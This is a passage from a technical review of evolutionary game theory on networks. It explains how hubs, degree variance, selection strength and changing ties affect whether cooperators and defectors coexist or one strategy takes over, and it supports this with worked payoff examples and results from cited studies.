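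Even when every player has four neighbours, cooperators and defectors do not always coexist. Szabó and Fáth describe preliminary simulations in which the two strategies coexist on a four-neighbour ring only if copying is not too noisy. Above a certain noise level, the population ends in full cooperation when $b$ is below a critical value and in full defection when it is above.

### A narrow band of coexistence

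Pacheco and colleagues (2009) report that defectors dominate regular networks for every value of the enhancement factor $F$ between 1 and 2. This seems to contradict the results above, but converting $F$ into $B$ removes most of the conflict.

Each cooperator in their game pays 1 into the shared pot, so two cooperators get $F-1$ each, a cooperator who meets a defector gets $F/2 - 1$, and the defector gets $F/2$. Dividing all payoffs by $F-1$ makes the reward equal to 1 and gives

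$$T = \frac{F}{2(F-1)} = B, \qquad S = \frac{F-2}{2(F-1)} = 1-B$$

When the payoffs are divided, $\beta$ must also be multiplied by $F-1$ to keep the copying probabilities unchanged. $F$ values of 1.5, 1.75 and 1.9 correspond to $B$ values of 1.5, 1.17 and 1.06. The 2012 time-dependent run used $B = 1.01$, which corresponds to $F \approx 1.98$, at the edge of the 2009 range.

On the square lattice with $\beta = 10$, Hauert and Szabó found that cooperators died out once $B$ exceeded 1.0211, which corresponds to $F \approx 1.96$. Coexistence thus takes up only the last 4 per cent of the range from $F = 1$ to $F = 2$, and a graph of the whole range would barely show it. The claim that defectors always dominate holds over nearly all of this range, but is too strong when $F$ is very close to 2.

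The band is also narrow in terms of costs and benefits. At the threshold on the square lattice, a cooperator's partner gains about 48 times what the cooperator gives up. Random regular graphs allow somewhat harsher dilemmas, but far less harsh than the limit of $B = 1.29$ predicted by the pair approximation, a common analytical shortcut.

The limits depend on the rest of the model. In the weaker dilemma, Szabó and Fáth report an extinction point of $b = 1.073$ on the square lattice at noise level $K = 1/\beta = 0.4$. In *Prisoner's Dilemma and Public Goods Games in Different Geometries*, Hauert and Szabó (2003) studied the same two-person game as Pacheco and colleagues on lattices with six or eight neighbours. Their players compared average scores from pairwise games and switched only to higher-scoring strategies, with a probability proportional to the difference in scores.

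With eight neighbours, the two strategies coexisted for $F$ between 1.735 and 1.9375, or $B$ between about 1.03 and 1.18. With six neighbours, they coexisted for $F$ between 1.675 and 1.8, or $B$ between about 1.13 and 1.24. These ranges are much wider than the one on the square lattice with four neighbours. When $B$ was above 1 but below these ranges, the dilemma was milder and cooperators displaced defectors completely. The same type of game on a homogeneous network can therefore end in full defection, a mixture or full cooperation.

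Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez found much less cooperation in their 2008 simulations of 10,000 individuals, in which players copied a neighbour with a higher payoff with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. Homogeneous networks with four, six or eight neighbours per player had a negligible effect on the prisoner's dilemma. They surveyed a wide range of games by changing $S$ and $T$ in steps of 0.05. Their mildest game in the family with parameter $B > 1$ had $B = 1.05$, so they could not detect a band that ends near 1.02. Their result still conflicts with the wide bands in the 2003 study, which suggests that the way players accumulate scores matters as well as the network.

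### Three strategies

Borders can also sustain more than two strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors, where each strategy beats one of the others and loses to the third. Szabó and Fáth describe a model in which two random neighbours meet at each step and the winner's strategy replaces the loser's. In a large well-mixed population, the three strategies rise and fall in endless cycles. In a finite well-mixed population, random fluctuations make the cycles grow until two strategies die out.

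On a large square lattice, each strategy settles at one third of the population, in patches a few sites wide. Every patch expands into one neighbouring strategy and gives way to the other. Different parts of the lattice are at different stages of the cycle, so the totals stay steady. A 10 by 10 lattice sometimes loses a strategy, but the chance falls very quickly as the lattice grows.

A third strategy can also let cooperators survive in a prisoner's dilemma that would otherwise eliminate them. In their 2005 paper, Hauert and Szabó added loners, who decline to play, leaving themselves and their partners with a fixed payoff of 0.3 each. This is more than two defectors get from each other but less than two cooperators get, and defectors still exploit cooperators. In a well-mixed population everyone ends up a loner. On a square lattice with $B = 1.4$, where defectors would otherwise take over,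 the population settled at about 27 per cent cooperators, 23 per cent defectors and 50 per cent loners.

On random regular graphs, also with four links per node, the three strategies settled at steady levels for $B$ between 1.02 and 1.18. Between 1.18 and about 1.26, their numbers rose and fell in regular waves across the whole population. Above that, the waves grew until one strategy disappeared and then a second, usually leaving only loners. The long-range links synchronised the cycles that stay out of step on a lattice. So with three strategies, equal degrees are not enough to preserve the mixture in harsher dilemmas, and it matters whether links are local.

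Bacteria provide an example of such a cycle. Some strains produce a toxin and are immune to it, some are only immune, and some are sensitive. The toxin kills sensitive bacteria. Immune bacteria outgrow the producers because they do not use resources to make the toxin, and sensitive bacteria outgrow the immune ones because they do not use resources for immunity either. In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and colleagues grew three such strains of *Escherichia coli* together. All three persisted on the surface of undisturbed plates, where bacteria interact mainly with those nearby, but only the immune strain survived in well-mixed flasks. The experiment does not test the effect of unequal degrees, because neither the plates nor the flasks contained anything like a hub.

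## Why hubs push a population towards one strategy

On a homogeneous network, each player has only a few neighbours, and a strategy's gains at some borders between strategies offset its losses at others. A hub with 50 links can convert dozens of neighbours before it changes strategy itself. The strategy that the hubs end up with therefore usually spreads to nearly everyone else.

Hubs first attracted attention because of how much cooperation they allow. Francisco Santos and Jorge Pacheco reported in 2005 that cooperators can dominate on scale-free networks even in the prisoner's dilemma. In *Evolutionary dynamics of social dilemmas in structured heterogeneous populations*, Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006) simulated 10,000 individuals playing prisoner's dilemmas, snowdrift games and stag hunts. They compared a fully connected population, networks with mild variation in degree, and scale-free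 networks. Cooperation increased with the variation in degree in all three games.

Comparing a cooperator and a defector with the same number of defecting neighbours helps explain the effect of hubs. With $B = 1.25$ and two defecting neighbours each, a cooperator with four links earns 1.5 and a defector with four links earns 2.5. The defector also earns more at any other degree they share. If the cooperator has ten links and the defector still has four, the cooperator earns 7.5, but a defector with ten links would earn 10. Unequal degrees by themselves help whoever occupies the hub, so the advantage for cooperators must come from what happens after the neighbours start copying the hub.

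### A star of six

*Bipartite Graphs as Models of Population Structures in Evolutionary Multiplayer Games* explains that a hub has two separate advantages. It plays many games, so it can accumulate a high total payoff, and many neighbours choose it for comparison. Both appear in a star of six individuals, where one hub is linked to five leaves that have no other links.

Let three of the six cooperate, with $B = 1.25$ and $\beta = 1$. Suppose first that the hub is one of the three. It earns 2 from its two cooperating leaves and loses 0.75 to the three defecting ones, which leaves 1.25. Each defecting leaf also earns 1.25, so either would copy the other with probability one half. A defecting leaf has nobody but the hub to look at, so its chance of switching when it updates is 0.5. The hub looks at a defecting leaf in three of every five updates, so its chance is 0.3. The cooperating leaves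 cannot switch. The gradient is

$$G = \frac{3 \times 0.5 - 0.3}{6} = +0.20$$

Now let the hub defect and three leaves cooperate. The hub earns 3.75 and each cooperating leaf earns −0.25, so a cooperating leaf copies the hub with probability 0.982. The hub's chance of switching is only 0.011. The gradient is

$$G = \frac{0.011 - 3 \times 0.982}{6} \approx -0.49$$

The number of cooperators is the same, but the population moves in opposite directions. The same calculation for other numbers of cooperators gives the following gradients.

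| Cooperators among the six | $G$ if the hub cooperates | $G$ if the hub defects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.09 | −0.13 |
| 2 | +0.04 | −0.31 |
| 3 | +0.20 | −0.49 |
| 4 | +0.24 | −0.66 |
| 5 | +0.15 | −0.83 |

When the hub and one leaf cooperate, the hub earns 0 and each defecting leaf earns 1.25. The hub's position can outweigh this lower payoff. The gradient is still slightly positive because four leaves can copy the hub, while the hub can copy only one leaf at a time.

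Under the same copying rule, every star ends up with a single strategy. A star that starts with three cooperators reaches full cooperation with probability 0.78 if the hub is one of them and 0.03 if it is not.

### Why cooperating hubs keep their lead

A cooperator's payoff rises as its neighbours copy it, while a defector's falls. This also happens on a homogeneous network, but a hub has far more neighbours to copy it. Pinheiro writes in his thesis that defectors at hubs "end up as victims of their own success". In the star, the cooperating hub's payoff rises from 1.25 to 5 as its last three leaves switch to cooperation, while the defecting hub's falls from 3.75 to 0 as its last three switch to defection.

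In the star, this decline comes too late to help cooperators, because the hub's payoff reaches zero only when none of them are left. In a larger network, another hub may still be cooperating. Suppose a cooperating hub and a defecting hub are neighbours with 50 links each, and half of each hub's neighbours cooperate. With $B = 1.25$, the cooperating hub earns 18.75 and the defecting hub 31.25. If six of the cooperating hub's neighbours switch to cooperation and five of the defecting hub's neighbours switch to defection, the cooperating hub earns 26.25 and the defecting hub 25.

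That reversal can be quick. Suppose each leaf has two links, so that it compares itself with its hub in half of its updates, and $\beta = 0.1$. At first, about ten leaves per generation switch to the cooperating hub's strategy and about eleven to the defecting hub's. Leaves also copy their other neighbour, but those switches go in both directions. The cooperating hub therefore overtakes the defecting hub in about half a generation. Its chance of copying one of its defecting leaves is only about 8 per cent per generation, because it updates about once and most of its neighbours earn far less.

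*Dynamics of collective cooperation under personalised strategy updates* describes the same sequence on a double star, a network of two linked hubs that each have their own leaves. When cooperation takes over, cooperators usually occupy one hub, form a stable cluster with its neighbours, capture the other hub, and then spread to the remaining leaves. The sequence can fail if a hub copies even one defecting neighbour before its cluster has formed. If hubs update less often, at rates inversely proportional to their degree, a hub that starts cooperating tends to keep cooperating long enough for its neighbours to follow.

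### When a hub can invade

Pacheco and colleagues turned this reasoning into conditions for a cooperating hub to earn more than a neighbouring defector. Let the hub have $z_1$ links, $k_1$ of them to cooperators. Let $k_L$ be the number of cooperating neighbours of a defecting leaf, and $k_2$ the number of cooperating neighbours of a rival hub that defects. The cooperating hub earns more than the leaf if

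$$\frac{k_1}{z_1} > \alpha + \frac{k_L}{z_1}$$

and more than the rival hub if

$$\frac{k_1}{z_1} > \alpha + \frac{k_2}{z_1}, \qquad \alpha = 1 - \frac{1}{B}$$

Both conditions follow from the payoffs. The cooperating hub earns $k_1 B - z_1(B-1)$, and a defector earns $B$ for each cooperating neighbour. The hub therefore earns more than the defector only if it has over $\alpha z_1$ more cooperating neighbours.

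With $B = 1.25$, $\alpha$ is 0.2, so a cooperating hub with 50 links must have over ten more cooperating neighbours than a defector to earn more. A defecting leaf with two links has one or two cooperating neighbours, counting the hub, so the hub out-earns it once 12 or 13 of the hub's 50 neighbours cooperate. To out-earn a defecting rival hub with 25 cooperating neighbours, it needs 36. Leaves therefore switch to cooperation first, a sequence that Santos and Pacheco described in 2006. As they switch, the hub's number of cooperating neighbours, $k_1$, rises. Meanwhile the rival's own leaves copy its defection, so its number, $k_2$, falls, and the hub can out-earn it more easily.

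Pacheco and colleagues conclude that in this game a larger hub has more difficulty gaining the advantage. A larger hub does need more cooperating neighbours, but they make up a smaller share of its neighbours. To earn more than a defecting leaf with one cooperating neighbour, an individual with four links needs more than 45 per cent of its neighbours to cooperate, while a hub with 50 links needs only 22 per cent.

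The conditions compare payoffs but don't account for how often players make the comparison. A defecting hub with 50 links compares itself with any particular rival in only one of every 50 updates, so it can keep defecting for many generations after that rival starts earning more. Meanwhile, its payoff keeps falling until ordinary cooperators with four or five links also earn more than it does and can convert it.

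In a second version of the game, Pacheco and colleagues let each cooperator divide a fixed total contribution equally among its games, so that a hub no longer pays the full cost in each one. If the leaves have $z_L$ links each and the average degree is $z_0$, the condition for earning more than a defecting leaf becomes

$$\frac{k_1}{z_L} > \alpha + \frac{1}{z_1} + \frac{k_L - 1}{z_0}$$

A hub's number of cooperating neighbours is now compared with the degree of its leaves instead of the hub's own degree. With the same $\alpha$ of 0.2, two-link leaves and an average degree of 4, a hub with 50 links needs one cooperating neighbour instead of 12 or 13.

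The effect on the whole population was just as large. On scale-free networks of 500 individuals, the threshold fell below 0.6 per cent, or three cooperators, even with $F = 1.25$ and $F = 1.5$ ($B = 2.5$ and $1.5$). The gradient was positive almost everywhere above the threshold, so in practice the population no longer faced a coordination problem. These thresholds come from arrangements built by hand, so they may be too favourable to a few scattered cooperators. On homogeneous networks, dividing the contribution only rescales $\beta$. The threshold in the ordinary game thus comes largely from the contribution a cooperating hub makes in each of its games.

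Dividing the contribution also helped cooperators in denser networks. With $F = 1.8$ ($B = 1.125$), cooperators on scale-free networks could hardly survive at an average degree above 10 in the ordinary game, but they survived at average degrees about four times as high when they divided their contribution.

### Why there is a threshold

A hub's many links multiply its losses as well as its gains. A cooperating hub has a positive payoff only if the share of its neighbours who cooperate exceeds $\alpha$. With $B = 1.25$ and 50 links, a hub with 25 cooperating neighbours earns 18.75, but a hub with five earns −6.25, less than any defecting leaf around it. Its neighbours are then unlikely to copy it, and it is likely to copy one of them. Hubs therefore spread cooperation when many individuals cooperate and abandon it when few do. Both processes reinforce themselves, so they produce coordination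 rather than pulling the population back towards a mixture.

Cooperation also has difficulty spreading to hubs. Suppose a lone cooperating leaf has two defecting neighbours, one of them a hub with 50 links, and $\beta = 0.1$. The hub compares itself with the leaf in one of every 50 updates and copies it in slightly under half of those cases, a chance of about 0.9 per cent per generation. The leaf switches to defection with probability 0.54 each time it updates, so it will probably defect long before the hub copies it.

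These two effects agree with the 2012 finding by Pinheiro and colleagues that the AGoS threshold $x_L$ rose with $B$ on Barabási-Albert networks. The share of cooperating neighbours that a hub needs to break even also rises, from 13 per cent at $B = 1.15$ to 20 at 1.25 and 26 at 1.35. The population's threshold differs from this share because cooperators must also take over hubs held by defectors. In *How Mutation Alters Fitness of Cooperation in Networked Evolutionary Games*, Ichinose, Satotani and Sayama (2017) obtained $x_L = 0.441$ with $B = 1.25$ and $\beta = 10$, also on Barabási-Albert networks of 1,000 individuals with an average degree of 4.

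The threshold falls as a simulation proceeds. The surviving cooperators are increasingly the neighbours of cooperating hubs, so fewer of them are needed for cooperation to grow.

A population can therefore begin below the threshold and still end in full cooperation. This explains how two runs from 2012, both with $B = 1.25$, $\beta = 0.1$ and half the population cooperating at the start, ended at opposite extremes. In one, the fraction of cooperators stayed high long enough for $x_L$ to drop below it, and cooperation took over. In the other, the fraction stayed below $x_L$ and the run ended in full defection. The difference was due to chance, including which strategies the hubs started with.

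The stable mixture $x_R$ is close to full cooperation on these networks because most isolated defectors cannot spread for long. Even a neighbour of moderate degree can earn more than they do. For example, when $B = 1.25$, a lone defector with two links in a population of cooperators earns 2.5, while any neighbour with four or more links earns at least 2.75.

A defector at a hub is more dangerous. With 50 cooperating neighbours it earns 62.5, while a neighbouring cooperating hub with 40 links earns 38.75. After 20 of its neighbours have copied it, the defecting hub earns only 37.5, less than the cooperating hub. But the population by then has 20 more defectors, so the damage can be considerable before cooperation recovers.

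Ichinose and colleagues tested how well these populations withstand mutation, which occurred with a small probability $m$ after each update. On Barabási-Albert networks, cooperation could still take over with $m = 0.01$, although the threshold was higher. On a square lattice, the same mutation rate removed the stable mixture and left full defection as the only equilibrium.

In this comparison, the lattice had the much milder dilemma, with $B = 1.005$ instead of 1.25. On homogeneous networks, mutation lowered the gradient most when cooperators were common, because a new defector can break up a cluster of cooperators. On Barabási-Albert networks, it lowered the gradient most when cooperators were rare, and Ichinose and colleagues suggest that hubs surrounded by cooperators resist the occasional defector. Their gradient counts only changes through imitation, so it leaves out the direct effect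 of mutation, which also creates new cooperators when almost everyone defects.

### Links between hubs

The pattern of links matters as well as the number each individual has. Santos and colleagues compared Barabási-Albert networks, in which the oldest individuals have the most links and are linked to one another, with other scale-free networks that had the same degree distribution but random connections.

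Cooperators did better on Barabási-Albert networks than on random scale-free networks. In snowdrift games, they eliminated defectors on both. In some stag hunts, they took over on Barabási-Albert networks but coexisted with defectors on random scale-free networks. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperators on Barabási-Albert networks survived larger losses against defectors.

The sequence on the double star helps explain the difference. A cooperating hub can convert its leaves without help, but it can convert a defecting hub directly only if the two are linked. Once cooperators occupy several linked hubs, these hubs raise each other's payoffs. When few hubs are linked, cooperation has to spread between them through individuals with few links, who earn little and are easily converted to defection.

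### Permanent cooperators, permanent defectors and switchers

The final fraction of cooperators does not show which individuals cooperate. *Dynamical Organization of Cooperation in Complex Topologies* (Gómez-Gardeñes, Campillo and colleagues, 2007) tracked every individual in networks of 4,000 with an average degree of 4. The simulations used the weaker dilemma, in which a cooperator gets 0 against a defector and the temptation is $b$. Each population settled for at least 5,000 generations, and strategies were then recorded for 10,000 more.

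Some individuals cooperated throughout the recording, some defected throughout, and the rest switched back and forth. The switchers were the largest group over a wide range of $b$, and they always separated the permanent cooperators from the permanent defectors.

On Barabási-Albert networks, the permanent cooperators always formed a single cluster that contained the hubs, while the permanent defectors formed several clusters. Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues also used Erdős-Rényi graphs, in which random links give individuals fairly similar degrees. On these graphs, the permanent cooperators split into several clusters as $b$ rose. The permanent defectors began as several clusters, which merged into one before defection took over completely.

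A cluster of cooperators is safe if every member earns at least as much as any defector next to it. A member with $k_c$ cooperating neighbours earns $k_c$, and a defector with $n$ cooperating neighbours earns $bn$, so the member is safe from any defector with at most $k_c/b$ cooperating neighbours. At $b = 1.5$, a hub with 30 cooperating neighbours is safe from any defector with 20 or fewer, while an individual with three is safe only from defectors with two or fewer.

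A single cluster also has less border than several small ones. On the Erdős-Rényi graphs, a much larger share of the permanent cooperators had a switcher as a neighbour, and the number of permanent cooperators fell abruptly as $b$ rose. On the Barabási-Albert networks, the cluster lost its outer members gradually and its hubs last.

The single cluster seems to depend on links between hubs. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma game in Random Scale-Free Graphs* (2009) applied the same classification to scale-free networks with random connections. In these networks, the cluster of cooperators broke into pieces, very few individuals cooperated permanently, and switchers were the most common type. Individuals with many links were still the most likely to cooperate.

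### How far one strategy takes over

The switchers show that heterogeneous networks do not always lead to a single shared strategy. Much of the difference from the 2012 results comes from the copying rule. In the 2007 simulations, players never copied a neighbour with a lower payoff, so defectors could survive indefinitely in places hubs could not reach directly.

Suppose a defector has two neighbours, each with one other link, to a large cooperating hub. When one of these neighbours cooperates, it earns 1 from the hub and nothing from the defector, who earns at least $b$, so the neighbour sometimes copies the defector. Once it defects, it earns $b$, far less than the hub, so it sometimes copies the hub and cooperates again. The defector never changes because it never sees a cooperator who earns more than it does. The hub never changes either, so the two neighbours keep switching forever.

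Under the Fermi rule, a defector can copy a cooperator who earns less. In the game with $B = 1.25$, a defector with one cooperating neighbour earns 1.25 and that neighbour earns 0.75. When the defector compares itself with this neighbour, it switches with a probability of 49 per cent if $\beta = 0.1$, so a pocket of defectors soon disappears. If $\beta = 10$, the probability is 0.7 per cent, and the pocket can last for hundreds of generations. The full takeovers reported in 2012 occurred at $\beta = 0.1$, where players often copy neighbours who earn less.

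Pinheiro and colleagues acknowledge that rules like the 2007 one can produce deadlocks on scale-free networks, in which case $x_R$ lies slightly below full cooperation. The 2007 results suggest a larger mixture, since the switchers outnumbered both other groups over a wide range of $b$.

Coexistence on a Barabási-Albert network differs from coexistence on a homogeneous network, where individuals are interchangeable. The same well-connected individuals cooperate throughout, while those with few links change strategy. The hubs settle on one strategy, but the rest of the population follows completely only if copying mistakes can eliminate the remaining pockets of the other strategy.

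Pinheiro and Hartmann (2017) point out in *Intermediate Levels of Network Heterogeneity Provide the Best Evolutionary Outcomes* that the two kinds of outcome come from networks at opposite extremes, with degrees that are either almost equal or extremely unequal.

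## How degree variance, selection strength and changing ties shift the outcome

Where a population falls between the coexistence seen on random regular graphs and the coordination seen on Barabási-Albert networks depends on how much degrees vary, how strongly payoffs affect copying, and whether individuals can replace their neighbours.

### Degree variance

The simplest measure of heterogeneity is the variance of the degrees. Dividing it by the square of the average degree gives the standardised variance, which allows heterogeneity to be compared between sparse and dense networks. On random networks, the standardised variance alone is enough to predict quite accurately how well cooperators do in a prisoner's dilemma. The approximate values below are for 1,000 individuals with an average degree of 4.

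| Network | Variance | Standardised variance |
|---|---|---|
| Random regular graph | 0 | 0 |
| Erdős-Rényi graph | 4 | 0.25 |
| Grown network, newcomers link at random | 6 | 0.4 |
| Barabási-Albert network | 20 | 1.3 |

The networks in the third row grow like Barabási-Albert networks, except that each newcomer chooses its two neighbours regardless of their degree. About a third of the individuals have two links, and the best-connected one typically has a little under 20.

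Pinheiro and Hartmann started from this kind of network and made it gradually more unequal. They grew networks of 1,000 individuals from a triangle, and each newcomer made two links. A parameter $\alpha$ set how strongly newcomers favoured individuals who had arrived early. At $\alpha = 0$ they chose at random. For larger $\alpha$, the share of individuals with degree $z$ falls roughly as $z^{-\gamma}$ in a very large network, with

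$$\gamma = \frac{1+\alpha}{\alpha}$$

The paper describes an individual's chance of receiving a link as proportional to its age raised to the power $\alpha$, but the formula for $\gamma$ applies to a slightly different rule, in which the $s$-th individual to arrive has weight $s^{-\alpha}$. Under that rule, $\alpha = 0.5$ gives $\gamma = 3$, the same exponent as a Barabási-Albert network. At $\alpha = 1$, the first arrival is linked to nearly 30 per cent of the population.

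Individuals played the prisoner's dilemma with parameter $B$ and copied by the Fermi rule. For each setting, Pinheiro and Hartmann ran 10,000 simulations of 5,000 generations and averaged the final number of cooperators. Since nearly every run ended with a single strategy, this average is close to the probability that cooperation takes over. (One formula in the paper adds 1 to $B$, but the stated payoffs are probably the right ones, because the values 1.15, 1.25 and 1.35 match those in the 2012 simulations.)

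When $\beta$ was below 1, cooperators needed a minimum degree of heterogeneity to have any chance of taking over, and harsher dilemmas required more of it. Above that minimum, more heterogeneity did not always help. At $\beta = 0.3$, the range of $B$ in which cooperators won nearly every run was widest for $\alpha$ between 0.6 and 0.9. At higher $\alpha$, cooperators could still win some runs in harsher dilemmas but lost some in milder ones.

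Pinheiro and Hartmann conclude that outcomes are best in societies that are neither very equal nor very unequal. They call this level of heterogeneity "intermediate" in their title, but the best networks had $\alpha$ from 0.6 to 0.9, which corresponds to $\gamma$ from 2.7 to 2.1, so they were more unequal than a Barabási-Albert network.

To find out why the most unequal networks were less reliable, researchers tested whether the final state depended on who started as a cooperator. They grouped individuals by degree as a fraction of the largest degree in the network, with the top class above two thirds. For each class, they calculated the correlation between an individual's initial strategy and the strategy that took over. For example, if a hub starts as a cooperator in 50 of 100 runs, and cooperation takes over in 40 of those but only 10 of the others, the correlation is 0.6. It would be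 1 if the hub's initial strategy always took over.

The correlation was strong for the top class wherever both outcomes were common, and weak for the other classes. At $\alpha = 1$ the top class often contains one individual. If half the population cooperates at the start, this individual is as likely to be a defector as a cooperator, which explains why cooperation won about half the runs over a wide range of $B$. Even with a cooperating hub, cooperation rarely survived when few others cooperated at the start.

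Pinheiro and Hartmann also calculated the AGoS after 150 generations, with $B = 1.25$ and $\beta = 0.3$. A single unstable threshold dominated the curve over the whole range of $\alpha$, so they did not observe a change from coexistence to coordination. They could hardly have seen one on this scale, because the network is not regular even at $\alpha = 0$, where some individuals have two links and others more than ten. The dilemma was also too harsh, since a regular network with an average degree of 4 would end in defection at $B = 1.25$.

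### Between regular and random graphs

Pinheiro, Santos and Pacheco studied Erdős-Rényi graphs with $B = 1.05$ in *How selection pressure changes the nature of social dilemmas in structured populations* (2012). A threshold already dominated the curve, and it lay close to zero when $\beta$ was above 1, so most populations moved towards full cooperation. A small degree variance, somewhere between 0 and 4, therefore seems enough to replace a stable mixture with a threshold. The evidence is indirect, because their curves for random regular graphs used a milder dilemma, $B = 1.01$.

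A gradual change in the network can still produce a gradual change in the level of cooperation. In *Robustness of Cooperation in the Evolutionary Prisoner's Dilemma on Complex Networks* (2007), Poncela, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues studied the weaker dilemma on networks of 2,000 individuals, where some links attached preferentially to well-connected individuals and the rest attached at random. Individuals never copied a neighbour who earned less. Cooperation fell smoothly as the share of random links rose. The permanent cooperators formed a single cluster on Barabási-Albert networks. This cluster occasionally split as soon as the network departed from that form, and it split more often as degrees became more equal.

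The initial number of cooperators was also varied, in networks of 4,000 nodes. On Erdős-Rényi graphs in harsher dilemmas, cooperators died out unless their initial share exceeded a threshold. Above it, the final level of cooperation barely depended on the initial share. A curve with a threshold $x_L$ and a stable mixture $x_R$ would produce this pattern. On Barabási-Albert networks, some cooperation survived on average from any initial share above zero.

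This reverses the pattern under the harsher payoffs, where Barabási-Albert networks have the clear threshold. The payoffs probably explain much of the difference. In the weaker dilemma, a cooperating hub loses nothing to its defecting neighbours, so it never gets the negative payoffs that lead hubs to abandon cooperation when cooperators are rare.

### Selection strength

Changing only $\beta$ can also change the dynamics on the same network. Pinheiro, Santos and Pacheco obtained the following results for four types of network, each with 1,000 individuals and an average degree of 4.

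| Network | $B$ | How the AGoS changed with $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Random regular | 1.01 | Defection favoured everywhere below 0.3; a stable mixture above that; close to defection again above 50 |
| Erdős-Rényi | 1.05 | Mainly a threshold, close to zero above 1 |
| Grown, random links | 1.1 | Mainly a threshold, close to zero above 1 |
| Barabási-Albert | 1.25 | One threshold below 0.28, falling as $\beta$ rises; above 0.28 the threshold rises slightly and extra roots appear near both ends |

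On random regular graphs, coexistence occurs only in a window of selection strengths. When $\beta$ is very small, copying is too random for a cluster's higher payoffs to matter, and the defectors' small advantage decides the direction of change. When $\beta$ is very large, defectors benefit from even the smallest payoff lead. On Barabási-Albert networks, a coordination dynamic persisted at every $\beta$. The table shows that coordination is robust on heterogeneous networks, but not how the four networks would compare in the same game, because $B$ rises from row to row.

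Pinheiro, Santos and Pacheco also measured the final level of cooperation after 5,000 generations, starting with half the population cooperating. On random regular graphs and Barabási-Albert networks, cooperation was highest at an intermediate $\beta$ for a wide range of $B$. Scale-free networks with many triangles showed the same peak. Erdős-Rényi graphs and networks grown with random links had no peak, and cooperation appeared once $\beta$ passed a certain value and persisted at higher values. Pinheiro and Hartmann later found an optimal $\beta$ only for $\alpha$ above 0.6, which agrees with the absence of a peak at $\alpha = 0$.

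Pinheiro, Santos and Pacheco attribute the peak on random regular graphs to copying mistakes, which help cooperators form clusters but also help defectors break them up. Stronger selection reduces both effects.

On Barabási-Albert networks, the size of the payoffs explains the outcome. Suppose half the population cooperates, with cooperators placed at random, and $B = 1.25$. High-degree cooperators (those with more than a third of the largest degree) then earn 18.3 on average, while medium-degree defectors earn 4.9. Among individuals with fewer than four links, defectors earn 1.4 and cooperators earn 0.8. The Fermi rule converts these averages into copying probabilities.

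| Comparison | Payoff gap | $\beta = 0.03$ | $\beta = 0.3$ | $\beta = 3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-degree defector copies high-degree cooperator | 16.9 | 0.62 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Low-degree cooperator copies medium-degree defector | 4.1 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Low-degree cooperator copies low-degree defector | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.85 |

Around $\beta = 0.3$, individuals with few links nearly always copy a hub when they compare themselves with one, while copying among themselves remains close to random. Cooperating hubs can then convert their neighbours, and pockets of defectors do not last. In the simulations, cooperation rose at about the $\beta$ where copying from hubs became nearly certain, and fell again where copying between medium-degree and low-degree individuals also became nearly certain. The agreement is suggestive, but the payoffs were calculated for randomly placed strategies,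 and copying soon groups the strategies into clusters.

These values of $\beta$ are difficult to compare with human behaviour. *Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010) fitted the Fermi rule to people's choices and obtained $\beta = 1.20 \pm 0.25$. But $\beta$ multiplies a payoff difference, so its value depends on the units of payoff, and 1.2 in an experiment need not correspond to 1.2 in a simulation. The participants also switched strategy spontaneously about a quarter of the time, which the simulations above leave out.

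### Changing ties

So far the links have been fixed. If individuals can drop a bad partner and find another, how long a link lasts depends on the strategies of the two individuals it connects, and this changes the game.

In 2006, Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak, in *Co-evolution of strategy and structure in complex networks with dynamical linking*, worked out the case in which links change much faster than strategies. Suppose a missing link forms at rate $f$, and an existing link between strategies $i$ and $j$ breaks at rate $\gamma_{ij}$. In the long run, the fraction of possible links between $i$ and $j$ that exist at any moment is

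$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{f}{f+\gamma_{ij}}$$

Links form and break many times before anyone changes strategy, so an individual earns what it would in a well-mixed population with each entry of the payoff table multiplied by the matching $\phi_{ij}$.

One example uses a harsh prisoner's dilemma with $B = 2$ and sets $f = 0.16$. Links between two cooperators break at rate 0.1, mixed links at 0.8 and links between two defectors at 0.32. These rates give $\phi_{CC} = 0.62$, $\phi_{CD} = 0.17$ and $\phi_{DD} = 0.33$.

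| Payoff | Original game | With fast-changing links |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperator meets cooperator | 1 | 0.62 |
| Cooperator meets defector | −1 | −0.17 |
| Defector meets cooperator | 2 | 0.33 |
| Defector meets defector | 0 | 0 |

A defector still earns more than a cooperator when both face defectors. Against cooperators, however, the cooperator now earns more, because its links to them last longer. The prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt, with a threshold at 37 per cent cooperators. In general this happens when

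$$\frac{\phi_{CC}-\phi_{CD}}{\phi_{CC}} > 1-\frac{1}{B}$$

The left side is 0 if mixed links are as common as links between cooperators, and 1 if there are no mixed links. In the example, the left side is 0.73 and the right side is 0.5.

The effect seen in the prisoner's dilemma also occurs in the snowdrift game, and hubs play no part in either case. In a snowdrift game with a benefit of 1 and a cost of 0.8, a well-mixed population has a stable mixture with one third cooperators. With the same link rates as before, cooperators earn more than defectors against both strategies, and cooperation takes over from any mixed start. Changing ties can therefore replace a mixture with a single strategy, which in this case is cooperation.

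The calculation works even when links do not change extremely fast. Pacheco, Traulsen and Nowak simulated 100 individuals, varying the ratio of linking speed to copying speed. The results clearly departed from the predictions for very fast or very slow linking only over about a tenfold range of that ratio.

Changing ties also affects who can copy whom. Van Segbroeck, Santos and colleagues (2011) separated this effect from the change in payoffs in *Selection pressure transforms the nature of social dilemmas in adaptive networks*. They found that the change in payoffs matters most under strong selection, while the change in who individuals compare themselves with matters most under weak selection. The effect under weak selection probably arises because an individual who keeps more links can be copied by more neighbours, even when they barely respond to its payoff. *Coevolution of Cooperation,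 Response to Adverse Social Ties and Network Structure*, a review of the same framework, reports that cooperation increases overall when individuals have more ways of reacting to bad partners.

When links and strategies change at similar speeds, the network becomes more unequal. Pinheiro simulated this case in a thesis chapter with Santos and Pacheco, which became a journal article in 2016. The simulations started from random regular graphs. With probability $\tau$, a step was an attempt to change a link; otherwise it was an ordinary copying step with $\beta = 10$. All individuals tried to keep links to cooperators and to move links from defectors to a neighbour's neighbour. If the two individuals on a link disagreed, the Fermi formula gave the probability that each would prevail. Its selection strength, $\beta_r$, was so small in the main simulations that their chances were nearly equal.

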